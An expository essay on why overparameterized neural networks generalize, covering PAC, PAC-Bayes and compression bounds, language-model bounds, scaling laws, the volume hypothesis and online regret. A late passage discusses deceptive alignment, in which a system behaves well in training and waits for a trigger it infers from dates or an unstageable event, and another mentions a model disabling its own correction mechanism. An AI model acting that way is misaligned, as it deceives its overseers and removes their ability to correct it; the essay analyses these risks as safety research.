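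This experiment sets a minimum value for a whole family of bounds. An agnostic PAC bound must hold for every distribution of inputs and labels, including one with random labels. With random labels, the network makes no mistakes in training but is wrong on 90% of new images, so any valid bound on the difference between training error and error on new images must be at least about 0.9. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error, as VC bounds do, has the same value on the true labels, because none of those three things has changed. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *uniform stability*, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the result, because it doesn't take the labels into account.

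*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the result in terms of simplicity. If the effective class were simple, the networks would have made mistakes when trained on random labels, which are impossible to predict, but they didn't. The paper also cites 2015 experiments in which test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed to fit their training data perfectly. Based on parameter count, one would expect test error to rise.

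### Where uniform convergence fails

Many later bounds replaced the number of parameters with *norms* of the trained weights, which measure how large the weights are or how far training has moved them from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change with the number of training images, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and always stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but two leading bounds grew roughly as m^0.68, because the norms increase with more data. Ten times as many images therefore cut the measured error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5. These results come from training that updated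 the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame *uniform convergence*, the technique behind the agnostic bound above. It requires training error to be close to true error for every predictor in a class at once. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, and the smallest usable class contains only the predictors that the training method produces on typical samples. They constructed a problem in which even that class gives a bound of almost 1, although every predictor in it has almost no error.

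The problem uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight and adds up the results. A few coordinates reveal the label, and many more contain random noise. Training gives the informative coordinates correct weights, but it also adds each training example's noise to the other weights, with a sign that depends on the example's label. For a training example, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct label, and the example's own noise contributes about 32. For a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing because it is nearly unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so the informative coordinates determine the prediction, and it is correct.

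If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the score of the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original, so the altered set is just as likely to be drawn as the training set. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of all samples, but these must be the same samples for every predictor. Each predictor has its own bad sample, and together there are too many bad samples to fit within that fraction.

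Nagarajan and Kolter also found this effect in a nonlinear classifier. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.5. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, which again have the same distribution as the training data.

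These results apply to bounds that limit the difference between the two errors in both directions, as nearly all existing techniques do. They don't rule out successful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, or for modified versions of a trained network. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a different classifier that is still accurate and has a small, valid bound. Most of the successful bounds for neural networks likewise apply to a modified network.

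### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam's Razor bound described earlier replaces the size of the class with a weight P(h) that the researcher gives each predictor in advance. For a predictor that may make mistakes, with a loss that always lies in a range of width Δ, it becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here R(h) is the expected loss of the predictor h on fresh data and R̂(h) is its average loss on the training data. Giving all 2^800,000,000 networks equal weight produces the vacuous bound again. A *compression bound* gives higher weights to predictors with short descriptions. A predictor h that compresses to C bits gets a weight P(h) of about 2^−C, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C, plus a small correction. The method used to find the predictor doesn't matter, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

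A *PAC-Bayes bound* applies the same idea to a randomized predictor, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The bound replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from a distribution P fixed before training. If the weights can vary a lot without causing mistakes, Q can be broad, which makes the divergence smaller.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They then gave each weight a normal distribution, initially centered at its trained value, and used gradient descent on the centers and spreads to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They centered the prior P at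 the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data.

For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, whereas counting 32 bits for every parameter would have given about 10 million. The resulting bound on the error was 16.1%. Bounds for the six networks trained on true labels ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and each holds with a probability of 96.5%. The measured error of the randomized networks was about 3.4%, so the bounds were five to seven times as high. VC theory gave no useful bound, because the best known upper limit on the 471,000-parameter network's VC dimension was 26 million, nearly 500 times the number of images.

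The calculation also distinguishes true labels from random ones. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same design on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the calculation gave 1.352, which is vacuous. The network's test error was about 50%, no better than guessing. The hypothesis class was the same in both cases, but fitting random labels moved the weights much further from their starting values.

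The argument from flat minima in the previous section lacked a proved way to convert flatness into simplicity. PAC-Bayes provides one, but only for the randomized network. The ordinary trained network, whose weights are fixed, had a measured error of 1.3–1.8%, but the PAC-Bayes guarantee does not cover it. Dziugaite and Roy note that extending the guarantee to this network may require additional structure.

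### Bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, or 10.8 *nats* if the logarithm is natural. Researchers usually call a bound on the loss non-vacuous if it is below the loss from uniform guessing, so a non-vacuous bound may guarantee only that the model does slightly better than guessing.

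The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true token a probability close to zero, so the formula's Δ would be infinite. The standard remedy is *smoothing*, which mixes a small amount of uniform random guessing into the model's predictions. Independence is harder to deal with because neighboring tokens depend on each other. Researchers first treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples, but a training set has far fewer documents than tokens. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the document-level bounds worked only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

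The theorem of Lotfi and colleagues uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones, so m can be the number of tokens, which is 1.2 trillion for the Amber dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, LLaMA2-70B takes up about 140 billion bits, and the square root in the formula is then about 0.2. If Δ were 20 bits, the penalty would be about 4 bits per token. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters, changing the models only by smoothing and *quantization*, which rounds the weights to fewer bits.

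Because the bound uses tokens, it limits only the expected loss when a new next token is drawn after each context in the training data. It does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative because many different tokens can follow the same context. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. Although the bound for training contexts is proved, this correlation is only an observation, so claims about new contexts that rely on it are heuristic.

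Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same quantity with a sharper inequality, which gives a lower penalty when the loss varies little from token to token. Their bound also applies to a smoothed and quantized model. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, they calculate a penalty of about 1.8 nats on top of a training loss of about 2. The resulting bound of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss. In practice, loss on new text is very close to training loss when a model goes through its data only once or a few times, so most of the 1.8 nats is slack in the bound.

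The word "provably" in the title applies to the inequality, which is proved for each model separately. The claim that the inequality gets tighter with scale also relies on measurements of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As these models got larger, the variation in loss fell at a predictable rate and quantization degraded performance less. Applying the trend to a much larger, unmeasured model is an extrapolation.

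Another way to reduce the penalty is to count something other than parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features that are active inside a model, of which there are tens of thousands at most. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token, barely below the guessing score of 15.62. The measured loss was 7.37. With 32,000 samples, the bound was 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, further below the guessing score of 17.97, and the measured loss was 6.43.

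Bounds can be much tighter when the learner starts from an existing model and changes very little. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies the extreme case, where the learner changes only the prompt. The class of possible prompts is still large. If all 20-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000 have equal weight, ln(1/P) is about 216, and the penalty with 100 training examples is slightly above 1. The paper therefore looks for more informative weights, which favor some prompts over others.

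The bounds that Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* come closest to measured performance. They study fine-tuning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model picks its tokens at random, which the usual bounds don't allow for, so they treat each answer as a fixed function of the problem and a separate list of random numbers.

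They first train a "teacher" without regard to its size. They then train a "student" to imitate it, starting from the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the student, they adjust only a very small set of numbers and round each to one of five values. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the proved lower limit on the student's accuracy, at 95% confidence, is within 6–11% of its measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's accuracy. In most of these domains the penalty for description length is 7–8%, so by the formula everything the student learned fits into about a kilobyte.

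This is a meaningful guarantee about a useful model, but it has strict premises. The problems the model is used on must come from the same distribution as the roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems in each domain. The base model must also be fixed before those training problems are drawn. This premise fails if the base model had already trained on them, which is possible because they come from public datasets. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for the much larger models in wide use.

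A held-out test still gives a tighter bound. With about 4,000 fresh problems, the formula for a single predictor gives a penalty of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the model doesn't need to be compressed.

### Measures that predict error without a proof

A quantity can help predict error even if nobody can turn it into a tight bound. Flatness is the best-known candidate. Dziugaite and Roy cite experiments in which training on large batches of examples tended to end in sharp minima and gave higher test error than small batches did. Theorists understand part of the mechanism. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, so larger steps lead to flatter solutions. But why lower curvature sometimes improves performance on new data is still listed as an open question by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026)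 in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

A norm-based measure can work in one comparison and fail in another. Nagarajan and Kolter found in earlier work that the distance between the trained weights and their starting values doesn't increase with a network's width, which fits the good performance of wide networks. But the same distance increases with the size of the training set, while the error falls. Comparing only networks of different widths could therefore make the measure seem more reliable than it is.

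In a large 2020 comparison, Jiang and colleagues examined more than a dozen generalization bounds and found that none was close to the true error in all the cases they tried. In the same year, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averaging results over many experiments can hide such failures, and that researchers should test a measure in the settings that are hardest for it.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) calls a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all distributions. Its first theorem proves that in the overparameterized setting, where networks have far more parameters than examples, no bound calculated only from the training set and the learned predictor is uniformly tight. The intuition resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. The same training set and predictor could occur under one distribution where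 the predictor is right on new inputs and another where it is mostly wrong, and a bound that gives the same number for both cannot be close to the true error in both.

The second theorem covers bounds that also depend on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain distributions, no such bound can be uniformly tight for it. Both theorems concern tightness over all distributions, so they don't rule out a bound that is tight on natural images or text. But such a bound needs an assumption about natural data that no calculation from the sample alone can replace.

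### Scaling laws and the case for a theory

The most successful predictions of a large network's performance come from *scaling laws*, formulas for how its loss falls as it grows. For language models that go through their data once, Finzi and colleagues give the widely used form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. If β were one third, eight times as much data would halve the last term. Researchers fit the constants to smaller training runs and then use the curve to predict larger ones. Developers have relied on such curves to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

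Simon and colleagues regard these laws as one sign that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They expect it to resemble physics more than PAC theory, predicting average behavior accurately instead of bounding the worst case. Conditions for such a science are unusually good because researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every weight at every step, which lets them test predictions quickly and discard the wrong ones. Simon and colleagues answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by saying that large networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Their strongest evidence is that calculations from simplified networks have correctly predicted the behavior of real ones.

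Some results have been proved under restrictive assumptions. Theorists can solve the course of training exactly for a network with no nonlinear steps, given suitable data and starting weights. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Theorists also have an exact solution for networks whose weights hardly change during training, and can use it to predict their test error accurately. But these networks don't develop new internal features as ordinary ones do, and the theory often overestimates how much data an ordinary network needs.

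Other results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. One of them shows how to scale the step size with the width, so that developers can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. Reusing settings this way works well in practice, but the theorem doesn't fully explain why it works at the widths people use. Many theorists assume that real networks behave approximately like infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the "Discretization Hypothesis" and say that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

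Scaling laws are fitted empirically. Several theories explain why the loss might follow a power law, but none can reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues propose this prediction as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

Someone could still turn a fitted curve into a claim with an ε and a δ by adding to the predicted loss a margin based on how far past runs deviated from the curve. That δ would account for ordinary scatter, but not for the chance that the curve changes shape beyond the largest run so far. The predicted loss would also still be an average over text like the training text.

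## The premises that stand in for a proof

Even without a useful proved bound, a developer can have reasons to expect few mistakes from a large network. Suppose a hospital trains a network on past prescriptions to flag dangerous combinations of drugs, and the network fits nearly all of its training data. The case for relying on it has four premises:

1. The inputs it meets in use will resemble the training inputs.
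2. The true pattern is one that the learner's built-in preferences favor.
3. Training returns a typical low-loss solution. In other words, the trained network behaves like most of the other networks that fit the same data.
4. Its errors aren't coordinated with one another or with what is at stake.

The conclusion is that this predictor's error in use is probably at most ε. The first three premises would be enough to support a claim about average error. But people who ask for a small ε usually also want the mistakes to be scattered and mostly minor, which requires the fourth premise.

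| Premise | Does a formal PAC theorem need it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Similar inputs | Yes, in the strict form that all examples and all new inputs are i.i.d. |
| 2. Favored pattern | Yes, for a low error. The agnostic version drops it, but then promises only to come close to the best predictor in the class |
| 3. Typical solution | No. The standard bounds cover every predictor that the method could return |
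| 4. Uncoordinated errors | No. The theorem limits only the average error |

### Similar inputs

The heuristic version of premise 1 is usually looser than i.i.d. and requires only that nothing common in use was very rare in training. Even so, if no kind of input is more than k times as likely in use as in training, the error in use is at most k times the error on the training distribution, because the probability of each mistake grows by at most that factor. With an error of 0.1% on the training distribution and k = 10, the error in use is at most 1%. If the inputs involve a drug that came on the market after training, no finite k exists, so there is no such bound.

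The premise is often reasonable, because a hospital's patients change slowly and developers collect broad training data so that few inputs are really new. But using a predictor can change its inputs. Doctors who rely on the checker may become less careful, so it starts to receive combinations that they used to catch themselves. A system that acts on its own predictions can also create situations that nobody has recorded before.

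Developers can collect the new inputs, label them and retrain. This works if the change is gradual, someone finds out the right answers, and the mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable. The standard theory covers little of this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that the theory's guarantees extend from i.i.d. data to stationary data, whose statistical behavior stays the same over time, but not much further.

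### A pattern that the learner favors

Premise 2 is needed because a learner has to assume something about its target, as the no-free-lunch theorem in the first section showed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from the previous bowls whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table counts the mistakes of two rules that both guess T on the first day.

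| History | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same as yesterday" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "Opposite of yesterday" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This is because a rule can be right or wrong on each of the three days, which gives eight possible records, and each record occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

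David Wolpert, who published the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much. The average gives every history the same probability, so the first two days carry no information about the third. This amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and Wolpert gives no good reason to assume that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept only the weaker claim from the first section, that every fixed rule does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

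In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't show it either, since "it has worked so far" supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of this argument. The second half causes trouble for premise 2. A developer who says that a network's preferences must suit a new task because they suited the old ones is making the kind of inference Hume questioned.

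Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The model, such as a hypothesis class, represents what the user is willing to assume, and the method can be judged relative to that model. By the agnostic bound, choosing the predictor with the fewest training mistakes from a finite class comes close to the best in the class, given enough i.i.d. examples from any distribution. Choosing the predictor with the most training mistakes converges just as reliably on the worst in the class. This is a good reason to prefer minimizing training mistakes, even though the two methods perform equally well under Wolpert's average.

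This justification is relative to the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) contrasts it with an absolute justification, which would show that a particular model works well in every situation. The no-free-lunch results rule that out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume was wrong to infer that a single assumption lies behind all inferences from experience just because each one needs some assumption. Instead of the uniformity of nature, the hospital has to defend something like "the danger of a combination depends mostly on a few properties of each drug", and pharmacologists have evidence about this narrower assumption. Their evidence has assumptions of its own, though, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that asking what justifies each assumption in turn eventually leads back to Hume's problem.

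Neural networks fit this answer less well, because the method is harder to separate from the model. Nobody writes down what a network's architecture and training favor. The usual claim is that they favor simple functions, and that real patterns tend to be simple.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises the best objection to this claim. The classical theorems give tighter bounds for small or inflexible *classes* of predictors, so a class of a few extremely complicated predictors gets the same bound as a class of equally many simple ones. The paper reports no known theorem that similarly favors simple individual predictors. Simplicity also depends on the description language. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite. Even the compression bounds of the previous section, which do apply to individual predictors, are tight only if the data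 suit the chosen coding scheme.

The paper considers three ways to justify its assumption without a proof. One is to say that the world is simple, which is hard to believe in general. Another is to say that simple patterns are available partly because of how people collect and organize data. The third is to defend the assumption separately for each kind of task. The third is the most useful here, because a claim about a particular subject, such as drug interactions, can be argued on evidence and might turn out to be wrong.

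There are known patterns that networks don't favor. A *parity* rule gives the answer yes when an odd number of certain switches are on. If all but one of those switches are known, and the last is equally likely to be on or off, yes and no are still equally likely. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains that parity is therefore hard for gradient training, because it doesn't break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn first. The paper also cites work showing that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased toward simple functions that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which these models fail to learn. A person can state a parity rule in one short sentence, so rules that people find simple may not be simple for a network.

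### Typical solutions and the volume argument

Some settings of a large network's weights memorize the training labels and are useless on any other data. Premise 3 is that training rarely ends in one of these settings.

The main argument for this premise is about volume. A learner could redraw all the weights at random until they fit the training data. If most of the settings that fit, by volume, also work on new data, this procedure will nearly always find one that does. Ordinary training will too if it behaves like the random procedure.

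Good solutions might fill more of the region because they tend to be flatter. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution twice as flat along each of N weights takes up 2^N times the volume, a factor of about 10^30 for 100 weights. It also describes experiments in which networks trained on data with incorrect labels reached solutions that did very badly on new data and had significantly smaller volumes.

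Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the effect directly in a tiny network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions from these inputs to the output. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly. The more complex the target function was, the worse the trained network did on new inputs.

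This bias can replace the size of the class in a PAC calculation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that if a random setting produces the target function with probability p, the random procedure tries about 1/p networks before it stops, which is roughly like choosing from a class of 1/p predictors. A target with a probability of one in a million then needs about as many examples as the class of 2^20 rules in the first section, however many weights the network has.

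Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes theorem to get a full bound. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training examples. If the learner draws its network at random from those that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and P(U) = e^−1000, the bound on the error is 9.6%, even though this probability is far too small for anyone to find such a network by guessing. If the labels are random, the bound is much weaker. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples yes or no, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a typical random labeling has a probability of at most about 2^−10,000. The bound then rises to 50% or more, as it should, because there is nothing to learn from random labels.

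P(U) depends only on the network and the training set, so if premise 3 is true, a researcher can estimate how well the data match the network's inductive bias instead of assuming premise 2. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) with an approximation based on very wide networks, and got fairly tight bounds that tracked the real error on standard image datasets. But the theorem covers only random draws from the networks that fit the training set. To apply it to ordinary training, they made what they call an informal assumption, that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, samples those networks close to uniformly. Their result is a good example of a heuristic PAC-style guarantee because it has an ε, a δ and a theorem, but needs that assumption to cover SGD.

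### Does training behave like random sampling?

The evidence on this gap is mixed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the 2022 experiments that gave the volume hypothesis its name, in which random guessing generalized about as well as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. The paper also cites evidence from 2021 that SGD approximately samples functions in proportion to how often random networks produce them. But in 2024, Peleg and Hein found that random guessing did worse than SGD, and attributed the 2022 result to how the networks were initialized and the loss was scaled. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics and mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

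Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between. Finding weights that fit that many examples by guessing is infeasible, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics that estimates how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the typical network that fit them all classified 28.5% of test images correctly, compared with 58.7% for a network trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the typical network reached 75.0% and the trained one 88.5%. The gap narrowed in most of their comparisons as data increased, but gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points at 600 examples.

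Premise 3, read literally, was therefore false in these experiments. The trained networks were better than typical ones, so an error estimate for the typical network would have been too pessimistic for them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the networks were small, with at most 152,000 weights that could each take only two values. Nobody has shown that large networks on other tasks are also better than typical ones.

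*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a number of training examples sufficient for randomly drawn solutions to generalize. Its experiments used 1,000 networks found by guessing instead of SGD, which may favor some solutions over others and so break the theorem's assumption of random draws. The UK government's AI Security Institute still lists as an open question which training conditions, such as learning rate or data order, reliably lead to which kind of solution.

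### Fitting the data for unwanted reasons

Even if training returns a typical solution, that solution may be one nobody wants. For example, if most dangerous drug combinations in the hospital's records come from intensive care, then "flag prescriptions from intensive care" is a simple rule that is usually right, but it depends on the ward rather than the drugs.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule plus the labels it gets wrong. Suppose the intensive care shortcut takes 100 bits and is right 95% of the time, while the real pharmacological rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Recording the shortcut's exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 3,100 examples, and the real rule does after that. In the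 paper's tests on partly synthetic data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this theory predicts.

More data is therefore a good reply to the objection, as long as the data include examples that the shortcut gets wrong. If the shortcut is right on every training example, it remains the shorter description no matter how much data is added, and only a change in the inputs will show that it fails.

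Alignment researchers worry about a more extreme case called *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable system behaves well in training only because doing so serves some unintended goal. Manfred raises a similar objection in the exchange under Soares's post. Almost any goal could lead a system to do this, whereas a system that behaves well for the intended reason must contain the intended goal, which may be much harder to specify. A preference for simple solutions could therefore favor a deceptive system.

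A defender can answer that such a system still has a low error wherever it can't tell training from use, and that it couldn't tell them apart if both came from the same distribution. Critics doubt that anyone can arrange this for a useful system, because a system that reads current text can work out roughly what year it is and whether it has been released. It could also wait for an event that its developers can't stage, such as someone publishing the factors of a particular very large number. The dispute therefore returns to premise 1, which is much harder to satisfy here than when it only required next month's prescriptions to look like last month's.

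### Uncoordinated errors

Premise 4 matters because the same ε can go with very different amounts of harm. Suppose one prescription in a thousand involves a life-threatening combination, and a mistake on one of these does 1,000 units of harm, while any other mistake does 1 unit. If the checker is wrong on 1% of prescriptions and its errors are spread evenly, the average harm is about 0.02 units per prescription. If it is still wrong on 1% overall but gets every life-threatening case wrong, the average harm is about 1 unit, fifty times as much.

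The premise is plausible for many tools because their errors come from smudged scans or odd abbreviations, which have little to do with how dangerous the drugs are. When errors are also unrelated to each other, a second check by a different method catches most of them.

The premise becomes much less plausible once something searches through the predictor's outputs. Suppose a planning system uses the predictor to score 1,000 candidate plans, and the predictor wrongly rates 1% of them as outstanding. About ten bad plans then have top scores, and a system that picks the highest score will probably pick one of them, even though the predictor is right about 99% of the plans. Copies of a network make the same mistakes, so running a thousand of them provides no independent checks. Networks trained separately but in the same way may also share many mistakes.

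Part of this problem has a formal remedy. A tester can treat the critical inputs as a separate distribution and apply the held-out bound to it. Similarly, a developer can test the predictor on the plans the search selects. But testing on critical inputs requires knowing in advance which inputs are critical and having enough of them, and the rarest disasters have few or no recorded examples.

### From online regret to an error bound

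Retraining as inputs change was the reply to the objection against premise 1. *Online learning* is the mathematical theory of this process. It has no separate training phase. In each round an input arrives, the learner makes a prediction, and then it finds out how good the prediction was and updates. The inputs may come in any order, and an opponent may even choose them. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is

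(total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best single predictor in H, chosen in hindsight).

The easiest case is a finite class H that contains a perfect predictor. The learner takes a majority vote of all the predictors that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those predictors were wrong, and the learner drops them. So it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on any sequence of inputs, however long. For a class of 2^20 predictors, that is at most 20 mistakes.

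If no predictor is perfect, the learner can give each one a weight, reduce the weight after each mistake, and follow a predictor drawn at random in proportion to the weights. With a well-chosen rate of reduction, its regret, averaged over its random choices, is at most √(T ln|H| / 2). For the same class and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 830 extra mistakes, or 0.83% of the rounds.

Turning this into an error bound takes one more assumption, that the rounds are i.i.d. The learner settles on its way of predicting in round t before it sees example t, so each example is a fresh test of the predictor then in use. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

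average true error over the rounds ≤ average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2T).

The average loss is at most the best predictor's average loss plus regret divided by T. If the best predictor in H was wrong in 2% of 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the limit is 2% + 0.83% + 0.48%, or about 3.3%. To get a single predictor, the learner can pick a round at random and keep that round's predictor, whose expected error is this average.

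Only the conversion needs i.i.d. data. The regret bound holds for any sequence, so it doesn't need premise 1 as long as feedback continues. It doesn't need premise 3 either, because it applies to the predictions the learner actually makes. Premise 2 is still necessary, because low regret against a class with no good predictor still means many mistakes.

### The claim that network training "in effect" has a regret bound

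In 2018, in the comments on an FAQ about his research agenda, Paul Christiano suggested that SGD on neural networks already obtains, in effect, an online regret bound. Christiano is an alignment researcher with a PhD in learning theory (interviewed in Filan 2021). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that gradient descent produces functions with "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but on which the network goes badly wrong. Christiano answered that a model can do poorly on data unlike its training data, but that developers can then retrain on the new data and repeat. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with such a bound.

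Developers can check some of this when a language model goes through its data only once. If they record its loss on each batch before training on that batch, they get exactly the learner's loss in the online setting. If the data are i.i.d. and the loss is between 0 and 1, the inequality above turns the average of these losses into an error bound without any theorem about regret. A regret bound would also let developers say *in advance* that the loss will be low, given that some good predictor exists. If training goes through the same data many times, the later passes don't test the model on new examples, so low regret on them doesn't limit the error on new inputs.

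The claim is also missing a hypothesis class. Christiano said in the same discussion that the network doesn't compete with any explicit set of predictors. Saying that a model "can learn to do X" means roughly that it competes with some set that includes a predictor that does X. Another commenter asked whether deriving a regret bound requires knowing the size of that set, which it does for the finite-class bounds above. Theorists have proved regret bounds for certain deep networks, but these depend on the network's width and expressiveness. Christiano's remark is a plausible hypothesis about training, but without a class or any numbers, it can't yet be used to derive a value for ε.

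Christiano also described the case that a regret bound handles worst, which he called the harder problem. The inputs change, and the model fails by dismantling the mechanism for correcting its failures. A bound on total mistakes does not limit the harm any one of them does. The majority-vote learner may make 20 mistakes, and if the third disables the process that was supposed to correct the learner, the count no longer matters.

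Christiano hoped to train models that never fail irrecoverably, even in a laboratory. He thought this might be feasible because a model could stay very far from anything irreversible, and because developers could search for inputs that cause such failures and train on them. One critic in the discussion doubted that avoiding catastrophe can be separated from the rest of a big task. If a system makes thousands of small decisions towards something as large as preventing a war, voting can compensate for random, independent mistakes. It is much less effective against many small mistakes caused by the same flaw in the system's model of the world, which the critic thought were more likely.

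## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

Held-out testing would require about 3 billion trials to show that a network fails on fewer than one input in a billion. Christiano and others at ARC hope to calculate the failure rate from the network's weights instead.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a model M whose inputs x are drawn from a distribution D. A program C, the "catastrophe detector", returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. If this estimate took little compute, developers could train the model to reduce that probability.

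Exact calculation is usually infeasible for a large network, so ARC uses heuristic arguments, in which sensible guesses replace whatever can't be calculated exactly.

### The presumption of independence

Most of the guesses take one form. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this default the *presumption of independence*. They ask whether the principle, which mathematicians have long used informally, can be made into exact rules.

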